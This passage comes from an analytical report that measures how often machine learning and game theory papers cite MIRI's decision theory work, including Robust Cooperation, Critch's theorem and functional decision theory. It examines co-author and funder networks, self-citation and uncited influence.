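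If the definition were loosened to include any work on cooperation between self-interested artificial agents, the outside rate would probably fall sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 papers on multi-agent learning became eligible and none of them cited either MIRI work. The outside rate would then be 6 out of 108, or about 6%. The same definition would have to apply to MIRI, whose researchers could have cited earlier studies of learning agents, such as Michael Littman's from 1994 and Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier's from 1998. Lin and colleagues cite both. If ten such works became eligible and MIRI had cited none of them, its rate would fall to 7 out of 28, or 25%.

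On these invented figures, the asymmetry ratio would be 4.5, but both citation rates would be low. Reporting only the ratio would hide the more important fact that two groups interested in cooperation between machines had mostly ignored each other.

The two rates also come from different periods. MIRI's papers date from 2014 and 2016, and the outside papers from about ten years later, so the outside papers show who cites the work now but not how long it took to catch on. There may have been few chances to cite it earlier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner write that research on these games was theoretical until recently, and they single out one previous experiment, a 2020 study in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation.

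### The two surveys of cooperative AI

Two broad surveys are natural places to look for citations to MIRI, but it is hard to say which side wrote them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) has Allan Dafoe, then at FHI, as its lead author, and most of its other authors, including Leibo, were at DeepMind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, has 44 authors. They include Leibo and Foerster from multi-agent learning, as well as Dennis, Critch's co-author on open-source game theory, and Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on program equilibrium.

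A citation to *Robust Cooperation* in either survey could come from people who already work on the subject, so it would not show that machine learning researchers had found the paper on their own. Surveys also cite far more work than research papers do, because they aim to cover a field. Including both surveys would add four eligible pairs and put the outside rate between 50% and 83%, depending on what they cite.

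The surveys may be more useful for helping outsiders find the work. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the 2025 report when explaining why interactions between AI systems matter, as do Duclaux and colleagues. Both cite *Robust Cooperation* separately for its technical content.

### Why an author might not cite MIRI

MIRI's share of machine learning's references is tiny because the field is so large. The field's size would not explain a low citation rate among eligible pairs, since these exclude papers on unrelated topics such as image recognition. Among eligible pairs, the rate is high. Four separate teams cited MIRI's work on programs reading each other's code within a year, which is evidence that it influenced later research.

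Much of the difference in citations between that work and FDT itself is due to relevance. Researchers who study players that read each other's code need a source for the idea that a program can cooperate after proving that its opponent will, and *Robust Cooperation* is the obvious one. They can use the theorem without deciding whether FDT, causal decision theory or something else is the right account of rational choice, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do. The two subjects do have a common origin. Barasz and colleagues say in *Robust Cooperation* that alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work, and they compare their version of the prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem.

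Critch draws the connection more directly, with an example of two FairBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist might say that either program would do better to print "defect". But a program that did so would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have read its code and not cooperated. Critch refers readers to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* for more on what a good decision means for a program whose code others can read.

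Glass cites the FDT preprint when considering how people entering the tournament should choose a strategy if they care about everyone's total winnings. Each could assume that the others' choices are fixed, or could ask what all such people should submit, since they are likely to reason alike. The second approach comes from FDT. Glass tried both and reached the same conclusion, that altruists do better to submit a strategy that shares conditionally than one that always shares. FDT was therefore useful in the paper, but the main result would have been the same without it.

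The lack of peer review has not stopped these authors from citing this work. All four papers cite the preprint of *Robust Cooperation*. Only Lin and colleagues also cite the workshop version, which, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference. They also cite Critch's theorem as a 2016 preprint, six years after a journal published it. The LessWrong posts cited by Glass and by Duclaux and colleagues had no formal review. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's paper, which did have to pass conference review, cites no forum posts, but one paper can't show whether reviewers discourage citing them.

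One author, Glass, does seem to have missed a relevant paper by Critch. Glass writes that researchers have achieved cooperation by proof only for agents written in a special fragment of logic, and cites *Robust Cooperation*. Critch had extended the result to ordinary programs with limits on their proofs, but Glass cites neither version of that paper. The proof searches would still be far too slow to run in practice, so the error hardly affects Glass's argument, but it gives readers an outdated idea of what MIRI's researchers had proved.

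Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also leave out Critch's theorem, but they cite his later paper with Dennis and Russell, so they clearly knew of this research. Similarly, Critch doesn't cite Kalai and colleagues, although he cites *Robust Cooperation*, which cites their paper. Three of the four recent papers leave Kalai out too, and nobody would take that to mean that computer scientists look down on game theory journals.

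## Who the citing authors are

MIRI's decision theory covers more than programs that read each other's code. FDT is about predictors and copies, and five papers from 2021 to 2023 are among the most likely in machine learning or game theory to cite it. All five deal with agents that others can predict, copy, simulate or read, and four passed review at major AI conferences. Because the five were chosen for their subject, they can't give a citation rate for either field, but their authors, funders and reference lists help show who brings MIRI's ideas into these fields.

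### What the papers take from MIRI

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn from rewards which actions to take, in settings where the reward depends on the program's general policy as well as its action at that moment. One example is a self-driving car. Once other drivers know that a type of car is always cautious, they cut it off, so caution slows the car down more than it would in a trial among drivers who don't know this.

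They also wrote Newcomb's problem in this form. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box then pays 10p on average and taking both pays 10p + 5, so taking both looks better whatever p is. But the agent's overall average is 5 + 5p, which is highest if it always takes one box. Bell and colleagues proved that many standard learning methods, if they keep exploring and settle on a policy at all, can settle only on a policy whose actions look best when the agent follows it. In Newcomb's problem the only such policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10.

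This is close to the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe in causal reasoning, but none of the paper's 32 references is to FDT or its predecessors. Bell and colleagues even analyse Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death predicts which of two cities someone will choose and waits there. Levinstein and Soares's paper takes its title from the puzzle, which Bell and colleagues credit to a 1976 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper.

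In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) asked what happens when one player can pay to simulate another. In their main example, Alice could give her $100,000 of savings to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system is honest, each gains $25,000, but Bobble could instead have it steal all her savings. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox first, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time and Alice runs the simulation five times out of six. At that rate of cheating, the simulation saves her an average of $7,000, the same as its cost.

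Kovařík and colleagues cite *Robust Cooperation* and Critch's theorem in one parenthesis, as part of a literature on the difficulties of programs analysing each other. None of their definitions or proofs depends on either work. They also compare their game to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same case as one of their main arguments for FDT, but Kovařík and colleagues cite only philosophers outside MIRI for it. They explain that the predictor in Newcomb's problem and similar cases usually follows a fixed rule, whereas Alice in their game decides strategically whether to look. This difference also distinguishes their work from FDT.

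In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let players see only a single, noisy number showing how different their policies are. Each player sets a threshold and cooperates if the number is at or below it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who lowers the threshold to defect more often also becomes less similar to the other player, who then defects more often too. With suitable noise, the harm from the other player's extra defections outweighs the gain from defecting, so both players keep cooperating. The researchers also tested neural networks in a more complicated version of the game. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. Without that training, the networks generally ended up defecting.

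This is very close to the twin prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues cite *Robust Cooperation* and Critch's theorem as earlier routes to cooperation, and explain why they want something less demanding than full access to the other player's code. They do not cite FDT. For the link between cooperating with a similar opponent and Newcomb's problem, they cite papers by Steven Brams (1975) and David Lewis (1979). They analyse the choices of the people who design the agents, so they don't have to say how an agent should reason about its copy. The designers are in an ordinary game and need no new theory of rational choice.

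*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda, is the only one of the four conference papers that cites work on FDT. Conitzer and Oesterheld ask how an AI system should play the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, and explain the causal and evidential answers. They add that philosophers have proposed other theories and cite *Cheating Death in Damascus* in parentheses as one of two examples, but they do not name FDT or say what it recommends. They also complain that philosophical decision theory "gives little guidance" on building agents that follow, for instance, the evidential theory. The same is probably true of FDT, since a programmer would need the account of counterfactuals that Schwarz and others found missing.

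Conitzer and Oesterheld give a little more space to programs that cooperate when they find a proof, but they print the code of a simpler alternative by Oesterheld. It cooperates at random 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. This random cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

They also cite *Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, for a weakness in this approach, which relies on the programs' designers to be rational and leaves open how the programs themselves should reason. *Embedded Agency* describes Newcomb-like problems as the question of what to do when the world contains several things that are approximately you.

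Only *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) builds directly on MIRI's work. One of the agents in the paper is CUPOD, or CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two CUPODs with a high enough limit defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Critch's version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it. This result depends on the theorem the paper cites.

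| Paper | Work on FDT cited | *Robust Cooperation* and Critch's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | None | Neither |
| Kovařík and colleagues | None | Both, as background |
| *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* | None | Both, as background |
| Conitzer and Oesterheld | *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in passing | Both, described briefly |
| Critch and colleagues | Not part of the definitions or proofs described here | Both, and the theorem is essential |

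Oesterheld and Conitzer knew about FDT but left it out of two technical papers, presumably because they didn't need it there. "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists", which they published in a philosophy journal, cites *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and they also cited the theory in a broad research agenda.

Newer papers give a similarly mixed picture. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem, lists the FDT preprint among its references. Most of the other works it lists are by philosophers, so the citation is doubtful evidence of interest from machine learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) is clearly a machine learning paper. It includes tests of learning agents on Newcomb-like problems and cites Bell and colleagues. It also says that causal and evidential decision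 theory both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem, a claim FDT's supporters would welcome. But it would be hard to call the paper outside work, because the infra-Bayesian approach to uncertainty began as a series of Alignment Forum posts and the code came from a project in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Such agents can reason about others running similar algorithms, which allows kinds of cooperation that ordinary learning agents can't reach. The idea is close to FDT and the abstract uses the phrase "embedded agency", but it credits AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent developed outside MIRI.

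### The people and their funders

Oesterheld is an author of four of the five main papers, all but the one by Critch, Dennis and Russell, and Conitzer is an author of three. Oesterheld also led the team that made a 2024 dataset of Newcomb-like questions. The apparent interest from several parts of AI research is therefore largely the work of one small group.

Neither of them appears as a MIRI employee in any of these papers. Oesterheld (2019) listed the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin as an affiliation on a *Synthese* article about the decision theory of agents that try to please an overseer. The institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, also supported Bell's project, as did the organisers of a 2018 AI Safety Camp. By 2023 Oesterheld and Conitzer were both at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University.

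Their closest tie to MIRI is "A theory of bounded inductive rationality", a 2021 paper on the theory of rational choice that they wrote with Demski and later presented at the TARK conference. Because of this collaboration, their later citations to MIRI are not outside citations by a strict definition.

The citing work also shares funders. Kovařík and colleagues thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures and a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also donated to MIRI. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* had the same three funders. Some of its authors also had money from Open Philanthropy or fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, and the Center on Long-Term Risk provided computing power. Conitzer and Oesterheld thank the Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures for supporting their agenda.

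Shared funding is weaker evidence of a tie than a joint paper is, because a donor who worries about advanced AI might support both MIRI and a game theorist who has never read MIRI's work. Bell and colleagues had funding from this community and still cited nothing from the FDT family.

### Removing the self-citations

The effect of these ties is easier to see in a larger group of papers. Adding the four recent teams' papers from the previous count and *When to take one box, when to take two* to the five main papers makes ten, nine of which cite MIRI's decision theory. The tally below covers 14 citations to *Robust Cooperation* or Critch's theorem, and three to FDT (the preprint or *Cheating Death in Damascus*). It counts each work once per citing paper, even if the paper cites two versions. Each row removes another set of citations from those left in the row above.

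| Citations removed | *Robust Cooperation* and Critch's theorem | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 3 |
| Authors citing their own work | 13 | 3 |
| Papers by anyone who has worked at MIRI | 12 | 3 |
| Papers by anyone who has written with a MIRI researcher | 6 | 2 |
| Papers with money from the Cooperative AI Foundation | 5 | 2 |

Excluding self-citations removes only Critch's citation to his own theorem. The organisational step also removes the same paper's citation to *Robust Cooperation*, because Critch used to work at MIRI, although he was at Berkeley by 2022. If only current employees counted, that citation would stay.

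Sixteen of the 17 citations are independent by the usual database definition of self-citation. The large drop, of seven citations, comes from one paper that Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote with Demski. Two of the three citations to FDT remain, one from Glass and one from *When to take one box, when to take two*. Ruling out Cooperative AI Foundation funding then removes Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's citation.

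The remaining seven are an upper limit, because a paper's acknowledgements may not mention that an author attended a MIRI workshop or has posted on LessWrong for years.

The result depends heavily on who counts as part of the community. Conitzer is the hardest case. He had been publishing on commitment in games since at least 2006, long before his paper with Demski. An outsider who reads MIRI's work, likes it and then writes a paper with one of its researchers is a good example of influence. A strict rule would count all of that outsider's later citations as internal because of the collaboration, and so would understate MIRI's influence on outsiders.

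A wider definition of the community would include people who have nothing to do with MIRI. If it covered everyone within two co-authorship links of a MIRI researcher, it would include Tuomas Sandholm, a leading researcher in computational game theory who wrote the 2006 paper with Conitzer. It would also include many of Russell's co-authors, because Russell wrote a paper with Critch.

Another possible test would exclude anyone who cites LessWrong, on the theory that they must be regular readers. This test is circular because it treats citing the community as proof of belonging to it. It would remove Glass and Duclaux and colleagues, leaving two citations from Lin and colleagues and one to FDT.

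A joint paper is probably the most useful test for separating inside citations from outside ones, because it is public, easy to check, and shows that two people have worked closely together. By this test, eight of the 17 citations come from outside. Six of the eight are to the mathematics of programs that read each other, and only two are to FDT.

### Testing the charge of mutual citation

Nobody in the 2014 dispute tested su3su2u1's charge of mutual citation or Alexander's reply that small specialities often look like that. The reference lists of later papers show whether the people now closest to this work mainly cite one another, but they can't establish what was true in 2014.

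Of the five main papers, three by Oesterheld and various co-authors offer complete lists to count:

| Paper | References | To the authors' own work | To *Robust Cooperation* or Critch's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| Kovařík and colleagues | 30 | 7 | 2 |
| *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* | 67 | 11 | 2 |
| All three | 129 | 21 (16%) | 4 (3%) |

For comparison, Molly King and colleagues (2017), in *Men Set Their Own Cites High*, found that nearly 10% of references in 1.5 million papers from JSTOR, a digital library covering many academic fields, were to the authors' own work. The rate for the three papers is higher, though it is about 9% for Bell and colleagues. Much of the excess comes from citations to Conitzer's earlier work on commitment and Oesterheld's on program equilibrium, both directly relevant. A paper with several prolific authors also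 has more past work to cite.

Citations to MIRI are rare in all three lists, and even together with citations to the wider community they make up less than half of each list. Kovařík and colleagues have 11 such references out of 30: seven self-citations, two MIRI works, the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell, and a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation. The other 19 are mostly to established work in game theory, philosophy and mathematics. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* even cites studies of genes in fire ants, amoebae and yeast that cause their carriers to help others with the same gene.

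On this evidence, the criticism that these authors mostly cite each other is wrong, but a weaker version holds because a few people with overlapping collaborators and funders wrote most of the five papers. Self-citation rates would not show these connections. For example, Kovařík and colleagues' citation to Critch counts as independent, even though two of the three authors had already written a paper with a MIRI researcher.

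Su3su2u1 had also claimed that people with PhDs who had worked with MIRI didn't seem to cite it once they were elsewhere. Critch, who has a PhD in mathematics, is a clear counterexample. His 2022 paper, written at Berkeley with two academics, relies on MIRI's work throughout.

Alexander's reply is plausible but untested. The JSTOR figure is an average across whole disciplines. A fair comparison would apply the same three steps to another speciality with perhaps a dozen active researchers and count how many of its citations remain. Without that comparison, the drop from 17 citations to eight might be typical of small fields or unusually steep.

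### What a map of co-authors can add

The largest recent study of separation between AI research communities, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looks at co-authorship instead of citations. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, by 20,690 authors. They classified each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

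Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. This figure appears to leave out mixed authors, who publish in both fields and make up 51% of the network. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. If mixed authors don't count, these rates imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one between the fields, or 4.9 out of 5.9, which is almost exactly 83.1%. If the same authors had paired up at random, about 51% of collaborations would have been within a field, so the separation is real, but it describes only researchers who publish in one field.

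The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the two fields.

None of this directly measures whether machine learning researchers read MIRI. A decision theorist and a reinforcement learning specialist could both count as safety authors, and a gap between them would then not show up. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, because these lack peer review, often duplicate conference papers and would be hard to collect without bias. Those are good reasons for their purpose, but the rule excludes the FDT preprint and the preprint of *Robust Cooperation* that all four recent teams cite. The collection also has no forum posts or journal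 articles. Only three of this report's five main papers appeared at any of the 12 conferences.

Co-authorship also differs from citation, since Lin and colleagues could build on *Robust Cooperation* without ever meeting the people who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship partly because citations have a direction, which makes it harder to measure how separate two communities are. But we need that direction to judge whether machine learning cites MIRI back.

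One of their methods does apply here. They removed the best-connected authors and measured the network again to see how fragile the connections were. Removing Oesterheld alone eliminates four of the ten papers tallied earlier and seven of the 17 citations. Those seven citations all come from papers published in 2022 or 2023. The recent papers by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, Lin and colleagues, Glass, and Duclaux and colleagues account for seven of the ten remaining citations.

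## Influence without citations and citations without influence

MIRI and Lightcone claim far more influence than one would infer from eight outside citations. But most of the influence they claim has little to do with decision theory, and much of it would never appear in a reference list.

### What MIRI and Lightcone claim

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, makes the broadest claims, mostly while asking for donations. In an application for up to $1 million through the funding site Manifund, its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that the two sites had majorly influenced the strategy of "basically everyone" working on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. He also credited LessWrong with a large effect on policy conversations "despite often not being directly cited". That phrase applies only to policy, where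 people seldom cite their sources, so he wasn't claiming that researchers use LessWrong's ideas without giving credit.

The evidence for influence without citations is mostly anecdotal. Matt Clifford, chair of a British research funding agency, told an interviewer that people in China had wanted to discuss much the same AI risks as a LessWrong post would. He added that he didn't know how much of the resemblance was causal.

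In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a 2024 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that LessWrong's ideas had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. A year later, it said its impression was that debates over AI regulation, including those over two California bills and the EU AI Act, owed a lot to thinking on LessWrong. It also conceded that 2025 had brought little new evidence on whether LessWrong produces intellectual progress.

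MIRI says it was the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligent AI as a technical problem and claims a "central role in building the field", but admits that its efforts failed to prevent what it calls the current emergency. In its latest fundraiser, MIRI (2025) reported that journalists now routinely mention the danger of rogue superintelligence, and that several members of the US Congress had found Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the subject valuable. MIRI does not claim in either place that its decision theory changed how anyone builds or trains AI systems.

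MIRI's staff have described fairly modest aims for the decision theory. One employee wrote that puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination showed that nobody properly understood good reasoning, and that developers without that understanding would be "flying blind" when they designed a system that reasons. The same employee wrote that the aim was never to make advanced AI follow a particular decision theory. Soares compared the problem to rocketry, where designing a rocket is nothing like working out the law of gravity but is much easier for someone who knows the law.

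If the comparison is right, the work could matter a great deal without any engineer using FDT directly. A machine learning researcher who discussed this with MIRI's supporters was doubtful, because updateless decision theory had little to do with understanding AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The researcher expected the same to be true of the first really powerful systems. One supporter replied that older theories of probability, games and rational choice had a lot to do with building such programs. The researcher accepted that MIRI's theories might one day be as useful, but would be surprised if that happened before powerful AI arrived.

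Even people who study the case for this research disagree about how it is supposed to help. Rice and Manheim (2022) call the wider programme, highly reliable agent design, one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. To reduce the confusion, they distinguish four arguments for it. An assessment of how much Open Philanthropy should support the programme put the chance that it would be applicable at very roughly 25%, and cited the lack of advocates among AI researchers as a reason for doubt.

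### Which claims a citation count can test

These statements combine four different claims, and reference lists are much better evidence on some than on others:

| Claim | Main evidence | What citations can show |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and LessWrong raised concern about AI risk | Statements by company leaders and politicians | Very little |
| They drew people into the field | Workshops, grants and careers | Very little |
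| They shaped alignment research | Researchers' testimony and forum posts | Part of it, if the count includes posts |
| They shaped methods in machine learning or game theory | Papers that use their theorems or definitions | Most of what is published |

The first claim has good support. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to an article in DT Next. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an investor.

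Few events have affected machine learning more than the founding of those two companies. But both were founded before the FDT preprint appeared, and helping to start a laboratory is different from supplying its methods. The influence also may not be what Yudkowsky would want, since MIRI now campaigns to stop the work these companies do.

The fourth claim bears most directly on whether machine learning and game theory have taken up MIRI's decision theory. A researcher who uses Critch's theorem in a proof has to say where it comes from, but one who started worrying about AI after reading Yudkowsky can publish for years without needing to mention that. Strong evidence for the first claim therefore can't make up for missing evidence on the fourth.

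### What researchers say influenced them

Testimony is the most direct evidence of influence without citations. In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure quoted researchers and forum contributors on 14 posts or series they had found valuable. Only one, *Embedded Agency*, deals directly with decision theory. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote that it gave him some understanding of MIRI's foundational research. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said it was the first thing he had read about alignment that seemed to address the right questions. Manheim wrote that its concepts had become "a key part of my basic intellectual toolkit".

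Of the three, only Manheim describes using the ideas. Shah's remark is evidence that the series explained MIRI's work well, but he may never have found a use for it.

A clearer example of uncited influence, from another subject, is a 2018 forum post by Alex Zhu that answered common questions about Paul Christiano's research agenda. Evan Hubinger later called it "a major contributing factor" in his decision to work on that agenda. Hubinger went on to be the first author of the paper on learned optimisation and to lead a safety team at Anthropic. Someone writing a paper on the agenda would normally cite Christiano and have no reason to cite a post explaining his ideas. If Hubinger remembers correctly, Zhu's post affected his career, but its citation count would almost certainly not reflect that.

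None of the people Lightcone quotes on the 14 posts says anything comparable about FDT. This is only weak evidence against such influence, because Lightcone was trying to show the value of its websites and had no reason to look for game theorists who had read a MIRI preprint.

The same motive makes it hard to generalise from the testimony. Lightcone chose favourable quotations for an appeal to donors, and many came from people who already wrote for LessWrong. People also tend to remember a good explanation as the moment they changed their minds, even if the change took months. But academics who think LessWrong has a bad reputation may play down what they learned there.

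A better test would be to ask a random sample of machine learning and game theory researchers an open question, such as which works changed what they chose to study. Researchers who named MIRI unprompted could then say what they did differently, and someone could compare their papers from before and after the change.

Testimony can also show that a reader knew the work well and still did not find it useful. Schwarz, the philosopher who refereed the FDT paper, called many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts "gems" but had always struggled with his writing on decision theory. When a referee reads a paper and rejects its argument, citation databases normally have no record of it.

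### Careers that began at MIRI or the forums

Several people have moved from this community into better-known institutions. Critch went from MIRI to Berkeley. Christiano, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation*, later headed the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Researchers like these could spread MIRI's ideas through conversations and supervision as well as papers.

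Researchers can change jobs without continuing to work on the same theory. Critch kept publishing on programs that read each other's code, so he clearly continued that research after moving. Christiano became known for a different research agenda, the one Zhu explained, so his later jobs are poor evidence that anyone at those institutions uses the mathematics in *Robust Cooperation*.

Some of MIRI's recruiting didn't involve its own theories. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described a programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety more easily. If the programme worked, MIRI helped supply the field with researchers.

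It is also hard to know what these people would have done otherwise. In December 2021, Lightcone brought about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about alignment and rationality. Lightcone wrote in its Manifund application that many went on to organisations such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, but gave no number. It had invited the most promising students it could find through student groups, so some would probably have ended up in similar jobs anyway. A fairer estimate would compare them with students who narrowly missed an invitation.

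The best-known careers are mostly successful ones, which may also bias the evidence. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski reported that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team, which did this kind of theoretical research, and that he had been out of work for over a month. Demski co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and a paper with Oesterheld and Conitzer, so he had done more than most to connect MIRI's theory with academic game theory. A list of former colleagues at Anthropic and Berkeley would leave him out. A less biased study would cover everyone who worked on decision theory at MIRI, recording where each person went and whether they kept working on it.

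### Ideas too familiar to cite

A third kind of uncited influence occurs when an idea becomes so well known that authors stop citing its source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Economists who mention a Nash equilibrium, for instance, often don't cite John Nash.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often papers use an idea without citing its source. They used a statistical method that groups words by the contexts they occur in to find phrases closely tied to particular papers. They counted a hidden citation when a later paper used such a phrase without citing any of the papers that introduced the idea. They found 343 topics in physics with hidden citations. The papers behind those topics averaged 0.98 hidden citations per ordinary one, but the ratio varied widely. The 1981 paper that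 introduced cosmic inflation, the idea that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast, had a ratio of 8.8.

MIRI's decision theory is unlikely to have many hidden citations, because they mostly occur with famous work. The papers that Meng and colleagues found to have hidden citations averaged 434 ordinary ones, against 1.4 for all the physics papers in their collection. Some papers with far fewer citations had hidden ones too, but the more often authors discussed a topic, the less likely each of them was to cite its source. The reference lists of recent papers don't suggest that authors now treat FDT as common knowledge. Glass and *When to take one box, when to take two* both give a reference for it.

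A phrase must also point clearly to one source. "Functional decision theory" and "FairBot" probably do, whereas "Newcomb's problem" points to Nozick. Somebody could search the full text of machine learning and game theory papers for the first two phrases and count how many of the papers using them don't cite MIRI's work. The search would miss papers that describe the ideas in other words and would have to exclude unrelated uses of the same names.

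LessWrong may have a better example of uncited influence outside decision theory. The term "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, began in comments on the site, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Lina Khan answered a question about hers while she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission. People who use the term rarely say where it came from, but using it doesn't show that they learned anything else from LessWrong.

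Some hidden citations can also be traced. For most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined in detail, around 60% of papers with a hidden citation cited another work, often a review or a later application, that cited the original. Similarly, a paper citing only Critch, Dennis and Russell's 2022 work on open-source game theory could still have been influenced by *Robust Cooperation*. Following references back one more step would find this connection, but it would also find many papers that MIRI influenced only trivially.

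### How much influence a citation represents

Citations can also overstate influence. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) report a 2018 survey of researchers who had published papers in 2015. They picked up to two references from each researcher's paper and asked how much each cited work had influenced the research choices in that paper. They received answers about 17,154 references from 9,380 people in 15 fields.

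After removing self-citations, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that about 54% of the references had at most a minor influence, such as adding a few sentences to a discussion section. Only 17.6% had a major influence, such as supplying the theory or method or motivating the whole project.

These are authors' own judgements, and only about 15% of the people contacted finished the survey. The fields included economics, electrical engineering, and the history and philosophy of science, but not machine learning. Still, the authors were best placed to know why they had cited something, and they could report influences that an outsider reading the text might not notice.

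Citations to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect a major influence. The estimated probability was 6.2% for a work with a single citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000, and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Counting citations may therefore understate the gap in influence between well-known papers and obscure ones.

PhilArchive lists 11 works by other authors that cite *Cheating Death in Damascus*. At these rates, 6.2% to 17.6%, one or two of them would have drawn on the paper heavily. This is only an illustration, because the specialists on Newcomb's problem are a small group and may read each other more closely than most academics do.

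Conitzer and Oesterheld cite *Cheating Death in Damascus* in passing, and it seems to have had little influence on their work. They could have cited a different alternative to causal and evidential decision theory without changing anything in their research agenda. A database counts this citation the same as one from a paper that built an agent around FDT.

The citation doesn't show that Conitzer and Oesterheld used the paper, but they may have learned something from it that they had no reason to mention. Only they could say how they would have answered Teplitskiy's question. So few papers cite FDT that it would be easy to ask everyone who wrote one.

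In a well-known case from sociology, Susan Leigh Star complained that people who cited her classic paper on "boundary objects" (things that several groups use in different ways) tended to miss key parts of the concept. A high citation count for FDT wouldn't necessarily mean that its readers had understood it.

### Visibility and reputation

A paper's citation count also depends on whether people notice it. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied over 8,000 machine learning papers that AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who both have large followings, shared on X (formerly Twitter). They paired each paper with an unshared one from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and with similarly prominent authors. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their unshared counterparts. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

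This might only mean that both men were good at spotting promising papers. Weissburg and colleagues checked the peer review scores, which were available for 939 of the 7,222 unique pairs, and found no significant difference. When they used the scores to adjust for differences that the matching had missed, the estimated effect of sharing became smaller but remained statistically significant. Review scores imperfectly measure how interesting a paper is to other researchers, so some of the remaining effect could still be due to good taste. Some randomised trials in other fields have found no significant effect of tweets on citations.

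An author's reputation also affects how often a paper is cited. MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* describes a study by Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang, who wanted to separate the effect of an author's status from that of the work's quality. They looked at papers published before their authors received a prestigious honour, and found that the honour brought these papers extra citations even though their contents hadn't changed.

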